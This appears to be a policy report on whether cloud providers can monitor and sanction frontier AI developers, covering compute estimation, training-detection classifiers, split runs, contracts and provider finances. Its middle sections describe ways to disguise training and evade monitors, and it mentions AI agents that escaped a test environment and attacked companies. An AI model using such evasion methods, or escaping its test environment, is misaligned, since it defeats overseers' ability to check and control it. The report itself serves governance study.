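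Payments Dive reports that the plaintiffs contend Visa excused MindGeek from its merchant standards because MindGeek generated so many transactions. No court has ruled on this claim, and Visa has said it should not be a defendant. If the claim is true, Visa found one merchant too valuable to discipline even though it had millions of others.

### Clothing brands after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western brands had been auditing their Bangladeshi suppliers for years, mostly under codes of conduct that the brands wrote themselves. If an audit found a problem, the factory usually had to pay to fix it. A brand that insisted on expensive repairs risked paying more for its clothes than competitors that did not insist on them.

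The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands and trade unions signed after the collapse, changed these terms. It was a legally binding five-year agreement with independent inspections, public reports on every supplier and mandatory repairs, as Just Style describes. Brands had to negotiate prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable, and make their suppliers complete them by fixed deadlines. They had to stop buying from any factory that refused to cooperate.

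More than 200 brands signed the Bangladesh Accord, and inspectors visited about 1,800 factories, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. IndustriALL is one of the two global union federations behind the agreement, so it isn't a neutral source. But outsiders can follow the repairs at each factory in the public reports.

Factories have made most of the repairs, but finishing them has been slow. According to an early progress report, factories had fixed, or said they had fixed, 81% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Only 107 factories had completed every repair (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Bangladesh*). By 30 June 2026, inspectors had recorded 156,325 problems at 1,773 factories and verified that 81% of them were corrected (RMG Sustainability Council, *Remediation Progress Rate Report*, 2026).

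Progress may have continued even though the two percentages are identical. The earlier one included repairs that nobody had yet verified, and the International Accord says its steering committee has since changed the calculation method. Inspectors also keep finding new problems, which make up 60,413 of the 2026 total. Still, nearly 30,000 problems had no verified repair in 2026, thirteen years after the collapse.

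The Accord also let the unions take the brands to arbitration. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands, alleging that the brands had not held their suppliers to the deadlines or made the repairs affordable, as Just Style's *Record settlement reached in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* reports. The tribunal allowed the cases to proceed, and both brands settled. They paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*.

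That is a small sum for a global clothing company, and the brands' names stayed confidential, so they suffered little embarrassment. But the cases established that a brand could not just abandon its promise, which made the promise close to the binding commitment in the previous section's example.

Brands and unions renewed the arrangement with further agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The RMG Sustainability Council, a body in Bangladesh, has run the inspections since June 2020. The current agreement took effect in November 2023. The International Accord reported 102 signatories early on, in *Over 100 brands sign the Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, and now lists 248.

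### A fund that profited from intervening

The best direct evidence that monitoring can make money comes from investment. Hermes, a British fund manager owned by BT's pension scheme, held about 1% of the British stock market through index-tracking funds. Its trustees thought these stakes were too small to justify intervening in badly run companies, because other shareholders would share the gains without contributing to the expense. In 1998 Hermes set up the UK Focus Fund to buy extra shares in underperforming companies and press them to change.

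For *Returns to Shareholder Activism* (2008), Becht, Franks and colleagues had access to the fund's letters, meeting notes and trading records. Between 1998 and 2004 the fund invested in 41 companies and actively engaged with 30 of them. It returned 8.2% a year after fees, 4.9 percentage points more than the British market.

To test whether the interventions caused this, the researchers looked at how share prices moved when companies announced changes that the fund had asked for. They counted a change only if the fund had listed it as an objective before investing and had raised it with the company's management. Prices rose by an average of 5.3% more than the market over the seven days around each announcement, leaving out those that coincided with other important news. Gains around all these announcements added up to 92% of the fund's outperformance. Most of that came from companies that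 had resisted the changes or accepted them reluctantly, which makes it less likely that the fund had just picked companies that were about to change anyway.

The fund had a strong sanction that it rarely had to use. Under British law, shareholders with 10% of the votes can call a special meeting and propose removing the directors. Hermes had shown it was willing to do this in 1997, before the Focus Fund existed, when it and another investor called such a meeting at a small investment trust. Shareholders voted by 97% to dismiss the whole board. In the next six years, only one special meeting took place at the companies the fund engaged with. The fund usually got what it wanted through private meetings and letters.

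Calling a meeting costs an investor much less than suspending service would cost a cloud provider. Hermes could impose this sanction without giving up its investment, and its shares gained value if the new directors did better. The fund's managers also received a share of the profits, and their bonuses could exceed £1 million in a good year.

An investor who bought shares when Hermes's stakes became public and held them until the end of 2004 would have earned 14.25% a year, more than the fund did, without doing any of the work. Becht and colleagues call this a crude comparison, and the fund's own figure is after fees. But it suggests that free-riding doesn't always prevent monitoring. The fund earned enough on its own stake to justify the effort, which is the exception Olson described.

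The study covers only one fund and says that its findings can't be generalised. Hermes gave the researchers access to the fund's records in 2004, when it already knew that the fund had done well. A less successful fund might have kept its records private. Earlier studies found that American institutional investors did little monitoring and gained little from it.

The gains also came from changes that investors could value within days, such as selling a division or replacing the chief executive. Investors usually can't value better safety that quickly, because a company that avoids a disaster usually has nothing to announce. Shareholders' profits also don't necessarily benefit everyone else. The median number of employees at the target companies was about 40% lower after the fund intervened, and the researchers did not assess the effect on workers.

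### Exceptions to each explanation

Bearing the loss helps to explain why boiler insurers inspected boilers and why the card industry enforces its data-security rules. American railways also bore much of the cost when a locomotive boiler exploded, because the explosion often wrecked the engine and damaged the track, but this incentive was not enough. Railways mostly left these boilers uninsured, and Fitch describes their losses as excessively heavy. Explosions fell noticeably after a federal agency began to regulate the boilers' design, construction and inspection, though Fitch had only a year or two of figures. Clothing brands, by contrast, have paid for factory inspections since 2013, although they bore almost none of the direct cost of a factory collapse.

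Even when a company can impose a sanction at little cost, it may be unlikely to do so. Visa could have blocked Pornhub in 2019, when PayPal stopped doing business with MindGeek, Pornhub's owner. The lawsuit alleges that by 2020 Visa had also received warnings from campaigners and from its own checks on MindGeek. Publicity in December 2020 made doing nothing much more damaging to Visa, although the cost of blocking the site had not suddenly fallen.

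It also mattered that Visa and Mastercard acted on the same day, because Pornhub could still take card payments after PayPal left on its own. The Accord similarly held competing brands to the same deadlines, so none could gain much by tolerating unsafe factories. A cloud provider therefore has reason to seek common rules with its competitors before it threatens to suspend a developer, at least if those competitors have spare capacity.

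But some monitors have succeeded without binding their competitors. Hermes made money while other investors did nothing. Hartford was the only American boiler insurer for 17 years, and factory owners who disliked its inspectors could go uninsured. It still found customers because owners wanted to know if a boiler was about to explode. An AI developer might similarly welcome a check on its security, because it doesn't want anyone to steal its models, but it is much less likely to pay someone to enforce a limit on its next training run.

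Outside pressure prompted both the Pornhub block and the Accord, but it played little part in Hermes's work, which the fund did for profit and mostly in private. Pressure can also come from the prospect of regulation. In 1869, when a bill for regular government inspections was already before Parliament, the Manchester association and a boiler insurer proposed that engineers should have to give evidence at inquests into fatal explosions. Bartrip reports that they expected this to reduce explosions and so discourage the government from intervening.

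Publicity is a less dependable reason to keep monitoring, because it fades. Visa restored MindGeek's advertising payments after the first scandal and stopped them again only after a court ruling brought the subject back into the news. The clothing brands had less freedom to relax because they had signed a contract with unions, which could still take them to arbitration three years after Rana Plaza. A cloud provider that announced strict safety terms after an AI disaster would face similar pressure to relax them later, unless someone outside the company had the right and the money to enforce them.

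## What can a cloud provider see, and what can it cut off?

A cloud provider runs the machines that train a frontier model, but it doesn't normally look at the model, the data or the code. It has to work out what a customer is doing, mostly from records it keeps for other reasons.

### Four roles

Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles in overseeing AI developers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They judged technical feasibility partly from interviews with six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

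As a securer, the cloud provider helps protect the developer's models from theft. It guards the building, installs security updates on the hardware, separates customers from each other and runs firewalls. The developer still has to control which of its own staff can access the model. Heim and colleagues think that a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

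Record keeping needs the least new work, because providers already keep detailed records for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. After an incident, those records could help show who had been using which machines. A provider acting as a verifier actively checks who the customer is, what kind of work it is running and how much computing it uses. A provider acting as an enforcer restricts the customer's access.

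Heim and colleagues deliberately separate verification from enforcement. A provider could act on evidence that someone else found, or it could report its own evidence to a regulator without cutting off service. So a provider that can't detect a breach might still be useful as an enforcer.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A customer can give a false name or address, but a company that rents tens of thousands of chips is hard to disguise. The provider's bill then shows which chips the customer had and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider these billing records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. From them, the provider can estimate how many calculations, or operations, the customer's chips carried out:

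operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × time × utilisation.

Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days, and each can do at most 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. If the chips average 35% of their top speed, a fraction called utilisation, they do about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. That is just above 10^26, the size at which a US executive order required developers to report a training run until the government rescinded the order in January 2025.

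But the bill doesn't show the utilisation. At 20% the total would be about 0.6 × 10^26, and at 50% about 1.6 × 10^26, so the provider couldn't tell from the bill whether the developer had passed the limit. It could narrow the range by reading the counters that record how many instructions the chips carry out, and by measuring power use and the flow of data between machines. Some providers already collect this kind of information to keep their equipment running well.

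Even an exact total of a developer's compute would not give the size of a single run, because the developer might have used the chips to train one large model or several small ones, or to answer users' questions. But no run can be larger than the total, so the provider can rule out many customers. A customer whose total is below 10^26 operations can't have done a run above that size with that provider.

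A provider can also track how much computing a customer uses while the work is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the limit, without looking at the customer's code or data.

### Telling training from serving users

To find out how much of the total went into training, the provider has to distinguish training from inference, the work a finished model does to answer users. The two produce different patterns of chip activity and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second for weeks, with little traffic to or from the internet. Inference follows users' requests, which arrive irregularly from outside.

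Providers have a commercial reason to understand how training and inference differ in their power use. Training chips all reach peak power at the same moment, which leaves little room to connect more machines to the same electricity supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises an earlier study that put this spare room at about 3% for training and 21% for inference.

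In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine basic readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to detect whether a chip was training an AI model. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work.

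A classifier with a 3% error rate can still produce more false alarms than correct detections when undeclared training runs are rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are undeclared training runs. The classifier would catch nearly all 20, but it would also wrongly flag about 30 other jobs. In practice the provider would only need to check the few customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, and it could ask them for an explanation before doing anything else.

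Rahman and Tajdari also tested their classifier against 20 families of disguise, such as mixing short bursts of training into inference. Its accuracy averaged about 92% on types of disguise not in its training data, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones, which they designed after studying how an earlier version worked. Disguised training across several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. This result is encouraging for monitoring frontier training runs, which use tens of thousands of chips, but the experiments used at most eight at a time.

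The format in which chips store numbers is a less reliable clue to whether a workload is training or inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models with low-precision numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precision than inference.

Disguise is also less of a problem with the best-known developers than with an unknown one. OpenAI and Anthropic openly train large models, so a provider doesn't need a classifier to discover that. The classifier would mainly help to check how much of a developer's computing went into a run that is subject to a limit.

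### When the customer runs the site

An ordinary cloud customer controls its own programs, while the provider controls the hardware and the software underneath. The customer can therefore disguise its work but can't easily change the provider's readings. This protection disappears if the developer leases a whole site and runs all the software itself. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) explains that an operator with that much control could invent the readings or replay old ones from permitted work.

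Gargiulo and Kulp tried a measurement that the operator's software can't change. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. After further work, the classifier caught at least 98% of the disguised training. However, the probe requires access to the machine, and probably someone on site to prevent tampering.

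A landlord could more easily put a meter on the electricity supply to the whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting the once-a-second rhythm of training, even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms 1% of the time.

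The most effective disguise was to greatly vary the amount of work in each training step. This hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, a developer using this disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

These results come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real site. The method detects a cycle in power use, so other work with a similar cycle would cause false alarms. Simpler power monitoring can confuse more kinds of work with training, because climate simulations and financial modelling can also draw a lot of power for long periods.

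A developer that runs its own software on a leased site would therefore be hard to monitor without its agreement. Under the Anthropic Direct plan, how much Anthropic's partners could see would depend on who controls the monitoring software and what the lease lets the partners measure.

### Work split between providers

A developer can avoid a limit by dividing its work among cloud providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe two ways. The developer could train a model partly with one provider, then copy the unfinished model to another and continue. Or it could train with several providers at once, exchanging updates between them from time to time. The second method is less proven, since the experiments they cite used only four servers with eight chips each.

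Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a developer does 0.6 × 10^26 with each of two providers. The model has exceeded the limit, but neither provider has seen a breach. A single provider can therefore show that a developer has broken the limit if enough of the work ran on its machines, but it can never show that the developer has complied.

Seferis and Fist think providers could detect most splitting if they knew their customers' identities and reported large jobs to each other or to a central body. They consider this manageable because they assume fewer than ten providers worldwide can host frontier training. They accept that a determined developer might still evade the system by training slowly. They aim to make a hidden run take at least three years, by which time other developers would be well ahead.

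Anthropic already spreads its work across several suppliers for ordinary business reasons, so one provider may see only part of a developer's computing even when nobody is cheating. To work out Anthropic's total, Amazon would have to tell Google how much Anthropic had used, or both would have to tell a third party. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with code numbers, but there are so few frontier developers that a competitor could probably guess whose numbers they were.

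### What machine data can't show

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. New and risky abilities tend to appear first in models trained with a lot of computing, but better methods keep reducing the amount required for a given ability. The danger also depends on the training data. The executive order set special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a provider can't see whether a customer's data contains any.

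Safety tests are just as hard to see. When a developer tests whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, the model answers a series of questions, which is inference. The provider's readings would probably look much the same if the developer were testing the model's grammar. The provider also cannot tell whether managers read the results or delayed a release because of them, as the developer's safety policy may have required.

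A provider could answer some of these questions by reading the customer's code and data, but Heim and colleagues regard that as unacceptable. Providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except to maintain their systems or when the law compels them. Customers rely on that promise when they store their most valuable secrets on a provider's machines.

Encryption is making it harder for cloud providers to see their customers' data. Data is usually encrypted when stored or sent, but a chip normally has to decrypt it to work on it. Recent chips, including the H100, can do this inside a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, which is called confidential computing. It would not hide the number of chips, the hours or the power draw, so the provider could still estimate how much computing a customer had used.

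The same technology might eventually help with monitoring. A chip could issue a signed statement that a particular program ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, without revealing anything else. A developer could use this to prove that it had run a required test. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated the technique in commercial use. An evaluator would still have to decide whether the test was good and whether the result was acceptable.

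### What a provider can switch off

A cloud provider can act long after the customer has signed the contract. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, contrast this with selling chips, where the seller has no direct control over the chips after the first delivery.

A warning or a refusal to supply more chips does not affect the developer's current work, though a refusal may delay its next model. The provider can also take away some of the chips the developer already has, or slow them down. Slowing a few chips could slow a whole training run, because each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, but the developer could respond by leaving those chips out.

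Suspending a customer's access stops the work altogether. Providers already do this routinely, and they can do it quickly because they control the hardware and the software that assigns it to customers. Suspending a training cluster delays a future model, while suspending the machines that serve users interrupts the developer's products immediately. The provider can also decline to renew the contract, which avoids a dispute over breach of contract but may take years.

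None of these steps deletes a model that the developer has copied elsewhere. Heim and colleagues say that providers can't currently target one dangerous model without seeing the customer's code or data, because they don't know which model is running on which machine. A contract could avoid this problem by requiring the developer to keep each major model in a separate account.

At a site the developer runs itself, the landlord may have no software controls. It might be able to cut the power or lock the doors, but this would stop all work at the site, including work unrelated to the breach.

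### What the terms allow

A provider needs the right to suspend a customer as well as the technical means. Standard cloud contracts include rules on acceptable use, and Microsoft (2025) describes its own in a statement about its work for the Israeli military. Customers must apply "core responsible AI practices" such as human oversight and access controls, and may not use Microsoft's cloud or AI services to harm people or organisations.

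These rules might cover a developer whose AI agents attack another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. They fit a skipped safety test much less well, because the developer may not have harmed anyone yet. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers add safety requirements for AI development to their terms. A provider would probably need such requirements to enforce a testing condition, and it would have to persuade its largest customers to accept them, since those customers can negotiate their own contracts.

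The terms should also state what the provider will monitor. *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal article, argues that, under US law, whether agreeing to terms of service counts as consent depends on how specific and clear the terms are.

### Parler and Amazon

Amazon Web Services stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, late on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. Over the preceding weeks Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that it said encouraged violence, and it gave the company about a day's notice of the suspension. The posts were public, so Amazon didn't need to look at private data to find a breach of its terms.

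Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She pointed out that the contract let Amazon suspend or terminate the service immediately if Parler broke its terms. Parler came back online in mid-February, after about five weeks, with a smaller hosting company.

A frontier developer would find it much harder than Parler did to move to a small host, because few companies have tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare. But its breaches would also be much harder to find, because the records of its safety tests are private, whereas anyone with an account could read the posts on Parler.

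### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit is more like a provider monitoring an AI developer, because the evidence was in private data. In May 2025, after protests by employees and others, Microsoft said it had found no sign that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to help. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or with other cloud providers.

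On 6 August *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that a military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft opened a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out.

Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's services, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The company's president, Brad Smith, explained the decision to employees in a memo. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had not opened any of the customer's files and had used its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages. These records supported parts of the newspaper's report, including details of how much storage the ministry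 used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

Microsoft presumably had the storage figures all along, since it charges for storage, but the figures alone didn't show that the files were recordings of phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Once Microsoft knew what to look for, its ordinary records were good enough to act on.

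As a sanction, Microsoft disabled only some of the customer's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It could do this because the customer's services were in separate subscriptions that could be turned off individually.

Microsoft also appears to have cut off the storage weeks after the recordings had gone, although the unit did lose the use of those services. According to a press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the journalists' request for comment.

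A developer could copy a finished model to another provider but would have more trouble moving a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips. A suspension is therefore more likely to work during training than afterward.

### Which conditions a provider could check

Safety conditions about the machines suit a cloud provider best. The table shows which facts the provider could establish from its own records and which it would have to learn from someone else.

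| Condition | What a provider could check alone | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a training run | Approximate computing on its own machines | Computing done elsewhere |
| Security standard | Its buildings, hardware and network | The developer's staff access and internal controls |
| Isolated test environment | Internet traffic from machines that the developer has declared isolated | Which machines should be isolated, and what the tests involve |
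| Testing before internal use | Almost nothing | An evaluator's finding |
| Incident reporting | Some unusual traffic, and complaints from victims | What the developer knew, and when |
| Following a published safety policy | Almost nothing | An evaluator's finding |

A cloud provider could help isolate test environments without reading any of the developer's data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reached the internet from a test environment. If a developer told its provider which machines must stay offline, the provider could block their connections or raise an alarm when they sent data out. This would not catch an agent that escaped through a connection the test was supposed to have.

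For conditions on testing and safety policies, the contract could require the provider to act on an evaluator's finding. It would name the evaluator, define the finding and specify the provider's response, such as withholding the next delivery of chips until the developer completes a missing test. The developer would also have to let the evaluator share the finding with the provider, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement might prevent this.

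The provider would then not have to judge whether a model was safe or conduct its own investigation before acting. Microsoft took seven weeks from the first newspaper report to the suspension. A provider with a clear finding and an agreed response could act within days, if it was willing to bear the cost.

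## Would a cloud provider gain or lose by enforcing conditions?

In the invented example, a month's suspension cost the provider $250 million in lost profit. Real providers have more than a monthly bill to consider, because they also own shares in the developers they supply, resell their models and often compete with them. Anthropic disclosed much of the detail about these ties in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market.

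### Two very large customers

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about 6% of Amazon Web Services' revenue, 25% of Microsoft Azure's and 45% of Google Cloud Platform's in the second quarter of 2026, according to Business Today.

On those figures, Amazon would keep 94% of its cloud revenue if it lost both developers. But its backlog, the future revenue that customers have already contracted to pay, depends on them much more. Jefferies put the two developers' share of the backlog at 45–50% for Amazon, 40% for Google and 30–40% for Microsoft. It also expected their share of Amazon's cloud revenue to reach 12–18% in the third quarter.

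Enforcement therefore gets more expensive for Amazon the longer it waits. A provider that insists on safety conditions before signing a contract risks losing the sale. If it waits until it has built data centres for the customer, it also risks having nobody to pay for them.

Oracle may have the most to lose from enforcing conditions. In 2025 it agreed a five-year deal with OpenAI worth $300 billion, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). That averages $60 billion a year, slightly more than Oracle's revenue of about $57 billion in its 2025 financial year.

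### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

A US company must file a document called an S-1, which describes its business and risks, before it can sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it about a week later. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum sums Anthropic owes three cloud providers whether or not it uses the capacity.

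The table compares these sums with Jefferies' estimates. The dates come from an earlier draft of the filing that Reuters saw, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The yearly averages assume equal payments each year, although Anthropic will probably pay less in the first years.

| Provider | OpenAI and Anthropic's share of cloud revenue | Their share of the backlog | Anthropic's minimum commitment | Average per year |
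|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6% | 45–50% | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Google | 45% | 40% | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $17 billion |
| Microsoft | 25% | 30–40% | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Anthropic can cancel its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to do what it promised. The Microsoft contract has a similar exception, but only for a breach that Microsoft has failed to fix.

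A short suspension could cost Amazon little. Anthropic would still have to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036, so a month offline in 2027 might only postpone some of the payments. That depends on whether the minimum falls when Amazon withholds service, which neither company has disclosed. Sean points out that the providers are paid only as they deliver capacity.

A wrongful suspension could be very expensive. If a court decided that Amazon had no right to suspend Anthropic, it might treat the suspension as a material breach and release Anthropic from the rest of the contract. At the 30% profit margin in the earlier example, $110 billion of sales would earn Amazon $33 billion in profit. A 1% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $330 million, which is more than the $275 million of profit on a month's service. Amazon could reduce the loss by selling the capacity to someone else,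 but it would still want a very clear right to suspend before it acted. Microsoft has a little more room for error because it could cure the breach by restoring the service.

All of this concerns when Anthropic may leave. Anthropic has not published the terms on which Amazon, Google or Microsoft may suspend it for its own conduct.

### A supplier that can leave on 90 days' notice

SpaceX has more freedom to enforce conditions. Its S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements under which Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side may terminate them on 90 days' notice. The two companies have since expanded their business to as much as $120.5 billion, but they can reduce or cancel the spending under certain conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

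If the same notice period still applies, SpaceX could tell Anthropic to complete a missing safety test within 90 days or lose the capacity. SpaceX wouldn't have to prove a breach, so Anthropic would have little to sue over. But SpaceX could use the same threat to raise its price. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November 2026 that if computing became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and offer a new contract at two to three times the current price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept.

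Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the right works both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if computing became plentiful and cheap. Neither man was talking about safety, but a developer will give up only so much to keep a supplier, and a supplier that demands a safety test may have to accept a lower price. SpaceX also needs the money. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company makes more than half its revenue by renting computing to Anthropic and Google.

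When the companies announced their deal in May 2026, Musk claimed a right that sounds like a safety condition. He wrote on X that SpaceX could take back the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI did things that harm humanity, but he didn't explain who would decide what counted as harm. In the passage Willison quotes, SpaceX doesn't mention such a clause. It mentions only the notice period, which would let it take the capacity back for that reason or any other.

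### Owning part of the developer

Microsoft held a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion in November 2025, when it also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. Amazon owns roughly 9% of Anthropic and Google owns at least 6.6%, according to Bloomberg calculations reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon also holds notes it could convert into a further 11%. Its agreement caps its stake at 12%, but Amazon can waive the cap.

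Owning shares in a developer makes both a suspension and a scandal more costly for a cloud provider, and a stake as large as Microsoft's in OpenAI can matter more than the computing contract. Microsoft would lose $1.35 billion for each 1% fall in OpenAI's value, more than five times the profit from a month's service in the invented example. Under that example's assumptions about an incident, the stake makes Microsoft more willing to suspend OpenAI only if the suspension would cut OpenAI's value by less than 1%.

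If a developer's customers can leave easily, the fall would probably be larger than that. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and some might not return after a month's interruption. Investors might also take the suspension as a sign that the provider had seen worse problems they didn't know about.

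Owning shares in a developer gives a cloud provider a good reason to raise concerns privately. A letter that persuades the developer to fix a problem makes an incident less likely without frightening other investors. So a provider with a large stake will probably prefer private pressure, which outsiders will find hard to detect.

The providers can't threaten to remove directors, as the activist fund Hermes did. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by its strategic business partners. These arrangements may ease worries that a large competitor could control Anthropic, but they leave Amazon with a lot of money at risk and few ways to protect it other than through the computing contract.

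### Selling the developer's models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through their cloud services. The provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023. The fees Anthropic paid to cloud providers and other resellers rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier.

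A cloud provider that suspended Anthropic's computing might therefore interrupt a product it sells to its own customers. Those customers would complain to the provider, which would lose its fees from the product as well as Anthropic's payments for computing.

But reselling also lets the provider apply a sanction to a single model. A provider that only rents out computing usually can't do this, because it can't tell which model is running on which machine. If Anthropic released a new model without a required test, Amazon could decline to offer that model and keep selling the older ones, losing only its fee on the new model. Anthropic could still sell the new model directly, so the sanction would reduce the harm only if many customers stayed with the older models instead of switching to Anthropic's own service.

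A reseller may also bear more of the blame when something goes wrong. A company whose data leaked because of a model it bought through Amazon would probably contact Amazon first. A landlord that supplied only the building and the power would face much less blame.

### Competing with the developer

Google would lose computing revenue by suspending Anthropic, but it might win customers for Gemini, its own family of models. Anthropic's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were $11.6 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month. If 5% of a month's sales moved to Google, Google would gain about $190 million in revenue, and some of those customers might stay.

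Rivalry therefore lowers the cost of enforcement and makes the threat of it more credible, but it also gives a provider a reason to suspend a developer that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic warns in its filing that the cloud companies could favour their own models and that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". If the providers could also demand safety records, they might learn about unreleased models.

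### Penalties that cost the provider less

Suppliers already attach conditions to their funding for Anthropic, but the conditions reward growth. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity, according to Mint. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

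Amazon could tie an instalment to safety in the same way. Withholding $5 billion would cost Amazon much less than suspending a service, because it would keep the cash and lose only the return on investing it. But the threat would put limited pressure on a rich developer. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi.

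Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, can collect a penalty in the form of higher interest. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, from Anthropic instead of cash rent. Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% annual interest, and those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Broadcom would earn an extra $40 million a year on each $1 billion of notes issued at the higher rate.

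A cloud contract could include a similar charge for breaking a safety condition. Suppose Amazon could add 5% to Anthropic's bill until Anthropic completed a missing test. On a bill of $11 billion a year, the charge would bring in about $46 million a month. Amazon would gain by imposing the charge, so Anthropic would have no reason to doubt that it would do so.

Amazon would also gain by reporting breaches that hadn't happened, so Anthropic would be unwise to accept such a clause unless someone else, such as an evaluator, decided whether it had broken the condition. And a surcharge might not stop a developer in a hurry. Anthropic's sales averaged almost $900 million a week in the second quarter, so a developer with similar sales might pay $46 million to release a better model a few days earlier.

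### Finding another supplier

A suspension achieves little if the developer can buy the same computing elsewhere. In late 2026 that would be difficult, though not impossible.

To find more computing capacity, Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts, including with former cryptocurrency miners, and has considered converting old coal plants into data centres, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. While short of capacity, it limited free use of its products and raised some prices. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, spoke in September 2026 of a "huge shortage" of the power and labour that the industry needs. Even Google agreed in June to pay a competitor, SpaceX, $920 million a month for computing, according to a briefing on the same page as The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*.

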